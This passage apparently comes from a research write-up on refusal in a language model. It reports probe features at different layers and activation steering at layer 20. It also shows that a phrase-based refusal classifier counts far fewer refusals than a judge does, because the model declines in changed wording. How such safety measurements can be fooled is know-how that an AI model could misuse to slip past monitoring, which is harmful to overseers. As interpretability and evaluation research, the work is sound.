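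For harmful requests, the most prominent features at layer 9 concerned step-by-step guides and chemical reactions, while those at layer 31 concerned apologies and safety warnings. So probes at the two layers could both separate harmful from harmless prompts while detecting quite different things.

The wording can also change while the model continues to refuse. Adding the harmful-request direction at layer 20 to questions about hidden instructions raised the rate of safety-related words and phrases from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. Part of the increase comes from stock phrases such as "I cannot provide", which were counted as safety-related. The model still refused more than 80 percent of the questions, but now the reason it gave was mostly that answering could cause harm.

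Refusal phrases are a poor guide to where the model decides to refuse. After the layer 20 intervention on questions about hidden instructions, the refusal rate measured by a phrase-based classifier fell from 100 to 35 percent, but the judge found that only 10 percent of the replies neither refused nor deflected. In most of the replies that the classifier no longer counted as refusals, the model still declined to answer, but in a different way.
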